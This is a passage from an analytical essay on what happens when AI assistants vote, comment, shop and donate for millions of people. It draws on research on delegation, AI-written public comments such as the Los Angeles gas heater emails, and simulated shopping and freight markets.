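| 11 experts with 91 votes each | 92% |
| One expert with all the votes | 70% |

Delegation helps here when the votes are spread over 91 experts and does harm when they go to 11. In *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (2018), Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia model voters who can see which of their acquaintances know more than they do. They prove that no delegation rule based on this information alone can improve on direct voting in some cases without doing noticeably worse in others, because voters can't see how many votes a popular expert already has. A rule that caps each delegate's votes can avoid this problem under suitable conditions.

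People also seem to delegate too readily. In *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (2022), Joseph Campbell and colleagues let participants pass their votes to better-informed members of their group. Delegation could have improved the results if participants had used it sparingly, but they delegated far too often. Their groups did worse than groups in which everyone voted, and worse than groups whose members could abstain instead of delegating.

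AI delegates make the number of delegates misleading. If each of the 1,001 people delegates to a separate copy of one model, the records will show 1,001 delegates with one vote each. When the copies all make the same mistakes, the result is no more reliable than the one in the last row of the table, with the model's accuracy in place of the expert's. A cap on delegated votes would not prevent this.

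DAOs are a natural place to try AI delegates, because their proposals are already text online and software can cast the votes. In early 2026, Free Systems named the blockchain project NEAR among those building AI delegates. Hall, who discloses consulting income from a blockchain investor, recommends using AI as one adviser among several rather than as an automated voter. There is still very little evidence about how faithfully AI delegates vote in DAOs or how often the people they represent check them.

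### Australia's group voting tickets

In Australia, delegates did use their votes strategically. Its senators win seats by proportional representation, and voters rank the candidates. If a voter's first choice is eliminated, the vote moves to the next candidate on their list. Until 1984 voters had to number every candidate, and at the 1983 election about one Senate ballot in ten was invalid. Parliament then let voters put a single "1" beside a party instead, and their ballot would follow that party's *group voting ticket*, a ranking of all the candidates that the party had filed before the election.

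The share of invalid ballots fell by more than half. Most voters marked one party and let it rank the candidates for them, and by 2013 more than 95% did so. New South Wales had 110 Senate candidates that year, so a single mark could let a party fill in more than a hundred rankings for a voter.

Parties used the tickets to make deals. Very small parties agreed to rank one another above the large parties, so that whichever of them lasted longest in the count collected the others' votes. In Victoria in 2013, Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a seat after receiving 0.5% of first-choice votes, although a seat required about 14%. Large parties made deals too. In 2004, Labor's ticket in Victoria ranked the socially conservative Family First above the Greens, and Labor's surplus votes helped Family First win a seat with about 2% of first choices. Many Labor voters presumably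 preferred the Greens.

Tickets could also go wrong by accident. In 2013 the WikiLeaks Party's ticket in New South Wales placed a far-right party above the Greens, which dismayed many supporters. The party blamed an administrative error. Anyone could have read the tickets before voting, but hardly any voters would study several lists of a hundred names.

After the 2013 result, a parliamentary committee recommended abolishing the tickets so that voters would control their own preferences, and Parliament did so in 2016. Voters are now asked to rank at least six parties or 12 individual candidates. If all of a voter's choices are eliminated, the vote stops counting. Opponents objected that this wastes some votes and makes it harder for new parties to win seats. Both objections have some merit, but the reform also stopped parties from guessing or selling the rest of a voter's ranking.

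### What AI would change

In most of these cases, people had little reason to pay attention, and accepting the default was much easier than the alternative. The few suppliers who wrote the defaults ended up with votes that nobody had exactly decided to give them. AI assistants could easily repeat this pattern, but they also make it much easier for people to give personal instructions. ISS sells custom advice to institutions, but an assistant could ask an individual Australian voter ten questions and draft a ranking of all 110 candidates for them to check, which no party ticket could do.

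The same technology could bring voting advice to people proxy advisers never reached. Individual investors barely respond to ISS, and most of them don't vote. If assistants made voting easy, many more might take part, and companies would hear from people they now rarely hear from. But an assistant's recommendation could become as influential among individuals as ISS's is among institutions.

Central changes would also spread faster with AI assistants. ISS supported 46% of social proposals from shareholders in 2024 and 15% in 2025, according to Carter and colleagues, who attribute the drop partly to political pressure. Different proposals may explain some of it. Still, any client that left the default in place would have changed its votes along with ISS. Clients could at least read ISS's voting guidelines, which it publishes and normally revises once a year. A provider can update an assistant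 on any day, and if the update changes how the assistant votes, the people it represents may have no published ticket or policy that would show them the change.

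## What do a million comments or signatures written with AI tell an official?

Votes produce a result under a fixed rule, but an official reads comments and petitions, or a summary of them, and then decides. So the influence of an assistant that writes them depends on what officials learn from comments and how they react when a great many arrive at once.

### What comments and petitions are for

Some comments give an official new facts. A resident might know that delivery vans block the route of a planned cycle lane every morning. Once one letter has reported this, a thousand copies add very little.

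Comments and signatures also give a minimum count of the people who care about a proposal, since most people who care never write. A letter used to show how much its writer cared, because writing it took effort. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor, says that public engagement has always relied on "some friction, some effort". He asks how a mayor or a senator can know what really matters to people if AI removes that effort.

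Suppose that 1,000 residents of the imaginary city would each spend two hours to save the kerbside parking, and 10,000 others would each spend five minutes to get cycle lanes. If a letter takes an hour to write, the council receives 1,000 letters, all in favour of parking. If an assistant cuts the time to one minute, the council receives 11,000 letters, 10,000 of them in favour of cycle lanes. In the first case the council doesn't hear from the larger group, and in the second it can't tell that the parking supporters care more. If a resident has given an assistant general authority to comment, a new letter takes the resident no effort, and the council learns even less from it about how strongly that resident feels.

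Effort was never a very good measure of concern, though. An hour's writing is easy for a retired solicitor and hard for someone with two jobs and little English, even if they care equally. AI makes writing easier, which removes some of that bias along with the evidence of concern that effort provided. Officials could learn to read less into each letter, so they are probably most likely to misjudge public concern while they still assume that each one took effort to write.

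### Letters that look different and letters that look alike

Organisations have long given their supporters a text to sign and send. Officials can usually spot these form letters because the wording is identical. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, sometimes publishes one letter to stand for thousands of copies. An AI model can make the same argument in a different letter for every supporter, and a search for identical text won't group those letters together.

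Similar wording is also becoming a less reliable sign of a campaign. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) examines an AI tool that the petition website Change.org introduced in 2023 to draft petitions from users' short descriptions of their causes. People in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access to the tool eleven weeks before Australians did, so the researchers could compare how petitions changed in the two groups. They estimate that the tool generated more than half of the petitions from people with access to it.

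Access to the tool added about 54 words to the typical petition, which had been 110 words long. It also made petitions more alike. The average cosine similarity between two petitions from the same week and country rose by 0.056, from 0.240. The petitions covered many different causes and most of their writers presumably had no connection to one another, so an official would have been wrong to treat the resemblance as proof of coordination.

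Independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive and better written, but these petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures or attract any comments. Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with a more varied vocabulary had tended to do well. Perhaps people who worked hard on the text also worked hard to find supporters, and the tool supplied only the text. Participation also stayed about the same, so easier drafting did not bring new people onto the site in those eleven weeks. But Change.org was already easy to use, and the tool might have made more difference somewhere with complicated forms.

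Elected officials seem to answer AI-written letters almost as often as letters written by people. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails, supposedly from constituents, to over 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails and an AI model wrote the rest. The AI-written emails received only 2% fewer replies. A reply doesn't show that a letter changed anybody's mind, and some offices may answer everything that looks plausible. But the legislators' staff were evidently not filtering out machine-written text, and models write far better now than in 2020.

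Staff may also use AI to reply. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) tested AI tools that help people draft answers to constituents. Many of its sample letters were near-duplicates. They came from Resistbot, which advertises that users can write and send a letter to a legislator in under two minutes. If both sides use AI, a resident's assistant could correspond with a legislator's while neither person gives the exchange much attention.

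### What the law asks and what people count

Before a US federal agency finalizes a rule, it must publish a draft, accept written comments and consider them. Christopher Marcum and Taunton Paine, who both used to handle such comments in government, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of each distinct argument matters more under the law. In principle, a million letters that make the same argument should count for about as much as one good letter.

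Some evidence suggests that agencies behave this way. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined 70,075 comments on 36 sets of EPA rules from 2010 to 2022. The study broke each draft into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a pollution limit, used AI to match comments to obligations, and checked whether each obligation changed in the final rule. Obligations changed 62% of the time when at least one commenter opposed them and 68% of the time when at least one supported them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the EPA had simply been adding up opinions, opposition should have led to more changes than support did.

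Obligations that drew five or more commenters changed more often than the rest (69% against 52%), but this could be because rules that draw many comments change more in general. Among obligations within the same rule, the difference was too uncertain to interpret. Most of the obligations that changed had drawn no comments. The sample contains only rules that the EPA finished, so it can't show whether a large number of comments ever persuaded the agency to drop a rule, which is where the number of comments might matter most.

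Journalists and campaigners pay attention to numbers. Marcum and Paine note that a federal proposal with more than 100,000 comments can attract a lot of press coverage. Such totals are becoming more common. Agencies that use the government's main comment website, regulations.gov, published an average of about 46,000 comments a year between 2000 and 2007, 279,000 between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million between 2016 and 2025. AI can't explain the early growth. Large-scale fabrication doesn't require modern chatbots either. The Federal Communications Commission, which has its own system, received more than 20 million comments on its net neutrality proposals, and Marcum and Paine attribute them largely to a bot scheme.

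Until September 2026, anyone could also inflate the public comment count on regulations.gov without writing extra comments, as Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. The form asked anyone who uploaded a document whether it combined several people's comments and, if so, how many. This was presumably meant for petitions with many signatures, but the website accepted any number from 1 to 999,999 and added it to the count. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, the count went from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

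That summer, reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal to change the rules for federal grants. The website showed 496,606 submissions received but only 164,654 posted, and Marcum and Haddad treat the lower figure as close to the true total. That is still a very large response, but it is about a third of what the press reported. On September 4 the General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form, and six days later it rewrote the description of the count. It did not correct the old totals, and a maintenance order for one type of Airbus aircraft still showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted.

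A gap between the number of comments received and the number posted isn't proof of cheating. The EPA received 121,798 comments on its proposal about which waters federal law protects and posted 2,095, probably because it had grouped form letters into 47 representative records. In that case, the larger number is the better guide to how many submissions arrived, and the smaller one is closer to how many different texts an official has to read. Neither is a count of people, since one person can write several times.

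### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The best-known case of suspected AI comments shows that a large number of comments can impress officials even when little may be known about where they came from. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models, using fees on gas appliances and sales targets that rose to 90% electric by 2036. The district estimated that this would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with at most a handful of comments on most agenda items. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

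The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for public campaigns. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, identifies the organiser as Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database, which works out at about one email for every 25 people contacted.

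The district's staff became suspicious and tried to check whether the senders were real. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, they contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Three denials are a good reason to investigate, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample may also be biased, because people who learn that a stranger has used their name have more reason to reply.

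Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, which suggests that the sender hadn't read the letter closely. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. This could be innocent, since platforms often send letters on behalf of their users.

It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick offers AI tools that personalise messages, and its website contrasts the results with repetitive form letters. But Clevinger has since denied using such tools in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. Later accounts have overstated the evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill that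 Cabaldon wrote partly in response to the case, quotes him as saying that AI generated at least 20,000 comments. It also quotes associations of cities and counties as telling the legislature that "many" people had denied sending the emails, although the district knew of three.

The effect of the emails on the vote is just as hard to establish. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they made a "massive difference" because the staff were not used to getting so many, but he said it in a sponsored article and had good reason to advertise his success. The board was also under a lot of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, and a federal court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in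 new buildings two years earlier. Around 250 people also joined the meeting, in person or online, and spoke on both sides.

Even if every email was genuine, the total would be weak evidence of public opinion. The senders would be about one in 850 residents, and they came from a list of people CiviClick expected to be receptive. A campaign with the same budget might have found 20,000 supporters of the rules just as easily. The board could reasonably have learned from the emails that some residents were worried about costs, but the people at the meeting could have told it that.

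In March 2026, state lawmakers asked for an inquiry into the comments, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), but no formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that spring. By June, the district had reviewed the emails' language and technical data and still could not say definitively that AI had written them, Planning Magazine reported. The emails came from a paid letter campaign, not from residents delegating to their own assistants, but the case does show how a board might react if 20,000 residents did delegate.

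A similar dispute is under way around San Francisco, where the air district wants to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, whose members include the oil company Chevron, and that district staff later recommended a one-year delay. The Council did not say what Chevron's money was for. Ten people named as senders of comments opposing the district's rules told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not sent them. The role of AI is disputed here too. Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction* states that one group in the dispute, the Common Sense Coalition, hired a company that advertises its use of AI, but that the coalition says its own campaign used none.

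### Surges in other countries

Schmitz and colleagues found their 84 cases through a more systematic search. They used AI models to list 2,288 government services in 12 countries, then looked for evidence about each. A service qualified only if an official or another credible source had blamed AI for a surge in requests, AI could plausibly have made those requests easier to make, and the requests had changed in a way that fitted this explanation. Fewer than one service in twenty qualified. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the cases.

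Because of this selection, the cases are useful examples but weak proof. Only 25 of them include figures for requests over time, and some of the increases that Schmitz and colleagues plot began before ChatGPT was released. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if so many officials in different countries had wrongly blamed AI. That is a fair point, but the officials may not have reached their judgements entirely independently, since they also read about AI in the news. In the South Coast case, a suspicion quickly became an accepted example.

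Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. AI can therefore make new facts in public comments harder to find, as well as making the totals harder to interpret. A planning officer who used to read two pages about a blocked driveway may now have to find the same complaint in twenty pages of legal argument.

The dataset includes consultations on environmental assessments in Germany, local plans in Britain and energy policy in Japan. German and Japanese authorities responded by dismissing submissions in batches. This saves time but could discard the one letter in a batch that contains something new.

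The Japanese consultation on a national energy plan drew 41,421 comments. *アメリカの規則制定手続における大量コメント問題* (Masaki, 2025), a law review article about mass comments in American rulemaking, summarises press reports that people had shared AI-written texts on social media and that the same phrases against nuclear power kept appearing. Some people were competing to send the most comments or to get a round receipt number. According to *Massive public comment submission with generated AI*, one person sent 457 comments. The government later replaced consecutive receipt numbers with random ones and told ministries they could publish rounded totals.

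Some of these people may have held strong and sincere views about nuclear power, but the total doesn't show how many did. It also isn't clear that a more reliable total would have had much effect. Arab News Japan cites a complaint from the CNIC, a Japanese organisation that follows nuclear policy, that ministries rarely revise a draft after public comment because they have already settled it informally with interested parties.

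### Who gets heard

One argument for letting people use AI is that participation is already unequal. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality in American rulemaking arises mainly before an agency reads any comments, because some groups are much better at finding and arguing about the obligations that affect them. A 200-page draft can contain hundreds of obligations. A trade association pays lawyers to read it, while the owner of a small dry-cleaning shop may not know it exists. An AI assistant could find the paragraph about cleaning solvents, explain it to the owner in Vietnamese and translate the reply into English. This would help the owner give the agency facts that only the owner knows, which are the part of a comment that matters most under the law.

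The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepts that AI has helped people draft comments and prepare testimony, and that it may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Kelly Hickler, a planner who works on public engagement, told Planning Magazine that online commenting has already made it easier for carers, shift workers and people with limited mobility to take part, and that a project people care about can easily attract thousands of legitimate comments. A sudden increase in comments may therefore come from people who already had opinions but lacked the time to express them.

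There is much less evidence about who benefits. The study of Change.org found no increase in participation. Schmitz and colleagues report that people now challenge refusals of benefits in German social courts more often because AI has made it easy, but there is no sign that they win more often. A comment that changes nothing may still matter to the person who sent it, but making it easier to comment does not necessarily give people more influence over the decision.

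The purpose of a tool also affects who gets heard. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, spent hundreds of hours trying to understand the English planning system when they opposed the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. They then designed Objector, an AI service that scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection, and writes the letter. It gives residents something closer to the expertise that developers can buy, but it doesn't help neighbours who want to write in support of new homes. If many people use such a service, the balance of letters will shift towards objections even though nobody's opinion has changed. A general-purpose assistant that asked residents what they thought before writing would be less one-sided, provided that its questions and defaults didn't favour one side.

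Restrictions on AI could also silence people whose comments are genuine. The civil liberties group Oakland Privacy told the California legislature that advocates have long sent emails by the thousand, often legitimately, and that officials could hardly tell which came from humans without invading the senders' privacy. Plummer, who wants the South Coast emails investigated, worries that new safeguards will discourage people from commenting.

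The law California adopted in September 2026 is meant to separate AI help from impersonation. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" with a right to comment, but people may use AI for their own comments if the "volume and frequency" are reasonably close to what an ordinary person would manage. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. That ban covers only AI, so it would not apply to a campaign that put people's names on letters with ordinary mailing software. The limit on volume applies to each person separately. If 20,000 residents each asked the same assistant to send one letter about gas heaters, each would probably be within the law, and the board would still have to work out what the letters meant.

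## What happens when assistants buy and give for millions of people?

A purchase sends money straight to a seller, and nobody has to interpret it the way a council has to interpret letters. Sellers who get too little money close, so customers together decide which bakeries and software companies survive, although none of them sets out to. Donors likewise decide which charities can pay their staff.

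A shared default can do more harm when assistants buy for people than when they vote for them. An assistant that knows nothing about its users is right most often if it guesses that they all want the most popular option. In a vote, that guess exaggerates the majority, but the same side still wins. If assistants buy staplers this way, the maker of the second most popular stapler loses every sale to these users.

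Companies already offer assistants that shop for people. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which compares products, fills baskets and makes routine purchases, and Meta's Muse, which can buy things with the customer's approval. Amazon's Buy for Me buys from other companies' shops.

### What shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see what AI models buy when they know nothing about the customer. Each page showed eight real products from Amazon in two rows of four. The researchers asked a model to pick one that would suit "a typical person", and repeated this 1,000 times for each of eight kinds of product, shuffling the positions each time.

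The models often favoured a few products, but not always the same ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. A seller's sales could therefore depend on which assistant its customers use.

An assistant's choice could also depend on where a product appears on the page. In a second experiment, the researchers varied prices, ratings and labels at random to estimate the effect of each. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, but about five times as often if it moved to the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left-hand column, and Gemini from the right side of the page. Telling the models to ignore position made no clear difference to Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect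 in Gemini. An "Overall Pick" label, which the shop awards, raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, so the shop has a good deal of influence over what assistants buy.

An AI provider can change which products sell by updating its model. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, so they reran their test with the same products and prices. The best-selling toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. A manufacturer could see its sales fall sharply after such an update without having changed anything itself, and might never learn why.

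Sellers can also adapt to the models. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's description using only its real features. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a quarter produced significant gains. One mousepad gained 22 points among GPT-4.1 buyers and 5 among Claude buyers, with no clear gain among Gemini buyers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that a shared assistant is dangerous because it turns millions of shoppers with different weaknesses into one predictable target.

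People also favour the top of the page and trust a shop's endorsements, and Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers for comparison. The models' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people. So the experiment is better evidence that assistants have strong defaults than that they shop worse than their users. The models tested are out of date, but *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues on a later version of the study, describes the same broad patterns with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

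Even a little information about a customer can greatly change what an assistant buys. With the original instructions, a 10% price cut raised the odds that a model would choose a product by about 20%. When the researchers told the models to put price first, the same cut raised the odds by 81% to 165%. An assistant that asked each customer one question about price would probably spread its purchases more widely, because it would no longer make the same guess for thrifty customers and fussy ones.

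### When the first offer wins

An assistant that has been told what a customer wants may still search for it poorly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had an exact list of the items and features its customer required. It searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

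The agents nearly always took the first acceptable offer. When three businesses made offers, the agents chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If most customers used such agents, a restaurant would gain more from answering faster than from improving its food.

Customers' total benefit (the value of what they got, minus the price) fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. But when the researchers gave the agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The technology could clearly help customers if something else did the searching well.

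Human shoppers in a hurry also take the first decent offer, but shoppers with more time keep slower, better businesses open. Those businesses lose that protection if everyone's assistant follows the same procedure and accepts the first decent offer.

### A market that answers back

Both experiments leave out what happens after buyers choose. In a real market, a popular seller may run out of stock or raise its prices, and customers go elsewhere. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) includes these reactions in a simulated freight market. Fifty AI agents acted for companies with goods to move. Every day for 30 days, each agent ranked three of 20 haulage firms, and the highest-ranked firm with room on its lorries took the load. Firms that turned loads away raised their prices, and firms that completed deliveries collected reviews.

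On the first day, a single firm attracted up to 38 of the 50 requests, or 76%. In a given market, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same firm, typically a cheap one with a good reputation. The agents hadn't communicated and had no earlier choices to copy.

The agreement didn't last. In one run, the favourite reached the maximum price within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Newcomers without reviews got work because the established firms were full. One excellent firm started with a poor rating based on only four reviews, served 81 loads, and finished with a rating close to its true quality.

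Across all the runs, the three most popular firms attracted 79% of first choices on day one and a little under half by the end of the month, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. As demand spread to other firms, the average price rose by about 80% and the benefit customers got from the market halved. In runs where prices were set to respond more slowly, the most popular firm lost its lead more slowly but ended up with a similar share. Demand spread mainly because lorries were full, while prices affected how quickly it spread.

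Ezaki and colleagues then tried to prevent the initial rush. Dividing the customers among the three companies' models made no clear difference, which is unsurprising if all three models tend to choose the same firm. But a modest effect might not have shown up in five runs. Showing how much room each firm had left worked much better. It reduced the top three firms' share at the end of the month from 46% to 29% and doubled the customers' benefit, mostly because far fewer loads went undelivered.

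The first-day figures are probably an upper bound, as Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge. All 50 agents had the same instructions, except that each was given one of five priorities, such as low cost or reliability, whereas real companies would configure their agents differently. Even with only their priorities differing, by the end of the month agents told to put cost first were mostly using different firms from those told to put reliability first.

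The self-correction also depends on the product. A haulage firm has limited capacity, but a software company can serve another million customers at almost no extra cost, so it never has to turn anyone away and may not need to raise its price. An early favourite among such products might therefore stay the favourite, and its growing number of reviews could attract still more assistants. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a seller whose review count doubled could charge 17% to 37% more without becoming less attractive to the models.

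### One recommendation and two routes

Agreement is most obviously harmful when people compete for the same space. Suppose 1,000 people drive to work by one of two routes. Each route takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 people who use it.

| Drivers on A and B | Time on A | Time on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 700 and 300 | 24 minutes | 16 minutes | 21.6 minutes |
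| 1,000 and 0 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

In the middle row, 400 drivers follow an assistant that recommends A, and the other 600 split evenly. The followers take 24 minutes. The others still average 20, so the advice has hurt only the people who took it. If everyone follows the advice, they all take 30 minutes, while the other road is empty and would have taken 10. An assistant that learned from this and recommended B the next day would move the whole queue to B.

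Drivers without the assistant can sometimes restore the even split. If they notice that A is slow, 500 of them can take B and 100 can take A. This works as long as no more than 500 people follow the recommendation. If 700 do, A takes at least 24 minutes even if everyone else avoids it.

The assistant can solve this problem without knowing anything about the drivers. If it tossed a coin for each of them, each route would typically get within about 16 drivers of half, and both would take about 20 minutes. The tosses do have to be random, though, because copies of one model often make the same choice even when told to differ, as Ballestero and colleagues found.

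Roads eventually let everyone through, but if 40 assistants ask a clinic for its only nine o'clock appointment, 39 fail and may all try for half past nine. The clinic could use the remedy that worked in the freight market by showing its remaining appointments and updating the list after each booking. Nothing similar would help with a popular concert. Assistants can make buying tickets faster, but when every fan has one, the fans still compete for the same number of seats.

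### Do investors with AI trade alike?

Financial markets might provide evidence from real purchases, since exchanges record every trade. But investors made similar trades long before AI because they read the same news. To show that AI makes their trades more alike, researchers need an event that changes access to AI without affecting the news.

*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses ChatGPT's outages to study whether investors rely on it. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), share trading volume fell significantly during outages, and it fell further for companies that had just released news. This suggests that investors rely on AI to respond to news. The researchers also found that trading with AI made share prices more informative in the long run, so the market as a whole may benefit. But a fall in volume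 doesn't show that the missing trades would all have been in the same direction.

Some more direct evidence comes from cryptocurrency. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, *When AI Fails*, as field evidence that access to generative AI has led to monoculture in that market. Its subtitle calls it a natural experiment, which is the right kind of design for separating the effect of AI from the effect of news that all traders see. But cryptocurrency traders are an unusual group, and one market is a narrow basis for conclusions about shopping or saving. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) notes that several financial regulators have warned that AI could lead small investors to trade alike, but that evidence remains scarce.

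Laboratory results are mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents copied others less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. But agents can agree without copying, as the freight agents did on day one. Agents that ignore one another can still make the same trade if they run on the same model and read the same report.

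Using several companies' models may not help much either. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions.

### Giving to charity

None of these experiments tested donations, so conclusions about giving have to rest on how assistants handle purchases. Some of that evidence probably carries over. If a donor says only "give $100 to a good cause", the assistant has to fall back on a default, and it seems likely to favor charities with a lot written about them, much as assistants favored products with many reviews. A researcher could easily check this by asking a model to choose one of eight charities, listed in random order, for a typical donor, and repeating this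 1,000 times.

Giving also lacks some of the corrections that markets have. Someone who receives a bad stapler can return it and complain, but a donor rarely sees what the money achieved. A charity doesn't raise its price when it becomes popular, and it may go on accepting donations after it has run out of good ways to spend them. In the freight market, newcomers got their chance because the favourite was full, but a new charity might wait much longer for its chance.

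Suppose 1,000 people give $100 a year each. Half the money goes to an international malaria charity and half to 50 local groups, which get $1,000 each. If 400 typical donors hand the choice to an assistant that always picks the malaria charity, the local groups lose $20,000 and get $600 each.

There are good reasons to welcome this. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, has estimated that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, so the $20,000 might save four lives. Many donors want their money to do as much good as possible but don't have time to study the evidence. If they asked the assistant to do that for them, it is carrying out their wishes when it sends all their donations to one charity, and the matching donations are no more suspicious than if 400 people had read the same careful report and chosen the same charity.

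But some of the 400 would have wanted to support the youth club their children attend. The assistant would have acted as a trustee for them when they wanted a delegate. A 40% cut could close the club, while the malaria charity would barely notice an extra $20,000. The loss would also be hard to reverse, because a closed club can't win back its donors when the assistant's default changes. An assistant could avoid much of this by asking donors whether they want to do the most good anywhere or support something close to home. It could even help small groups by finding local charities donors had never heard of.

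When many people give through one company, that company can end the payments to all their chosen charities at once, as Amazon did when it closed AmazonSmile in 2023. The scheme automatically gave 0.5% of the price of eligible purchases to a charity that the shopper had chosen from more than a million organisations. Amazon said it closed the scheme because the money was spread too thin to have much impact.

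### Buying together

Agreement can also give buyers more bargaining power. Suppose two manufacturers sell similar washing machines for $400, and each machine costs $300 to make. If 10,000 customers shop separately and split evenly, each manufacturer makes $500,000 above its production costs. But suppose one assistant represents all 10,000 and promises every order to the manufacturer with the lower price. A manufacturer that wins the orders at $360 makes $600,000, and one that loses them makes nothing, so both have a strong reason to cut prices. At $360, the customers save a total of $400,000.

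Large companies already get discounts of this kind, and assistants could extend them to households that have never had bargaining power. The customers would have to accept whichever machine won. In the longer term, the losing manufacturer could go out of business, which would let the winner raise its price.

The savings might not reach customers. MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* compares a retailer's assistant to the shoes at a bowling alley, which are convenient but belong to the house. The retailer has a reason to make the assistant favour the seller. A provider that controlled 10,000 orders could likewise ask manufacturers for a commission instead of a discount.

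Competition law might treat joint buying as coordination, depending on who the buyers are and what they have agreed. American law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and parallel behaviour alone does not prove one. Thousands of people who use the same assistant have probably not agreed to anything with one another. An assistant that gathers their orders and bargains for them looks more like an agreement, but so does a buying club, and competition authorities generally tolerate joint purchasing by small buyers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause problems if the buyers' combined share is no more than 15% of the markets where they buy and sell. European competition rules apply to businesses, not to households shopping for themselves.

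Rival businesses are in a riskier position. If several supermarkets let one assistant negotiate what they pay farmers for milk, they could look much like a buyers' cartel, in which competitors secretly agree to hold down the price of their supplies. Ballestero and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said companies should be asking "whether the tool facilitates coordination with competitors". That could be hard to answer, because the 50 companies in the freight simulation never communicated with each other and most still chose the same haulage firm on the first morning.

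## Is it legitimate to add up choices that one assistant made?

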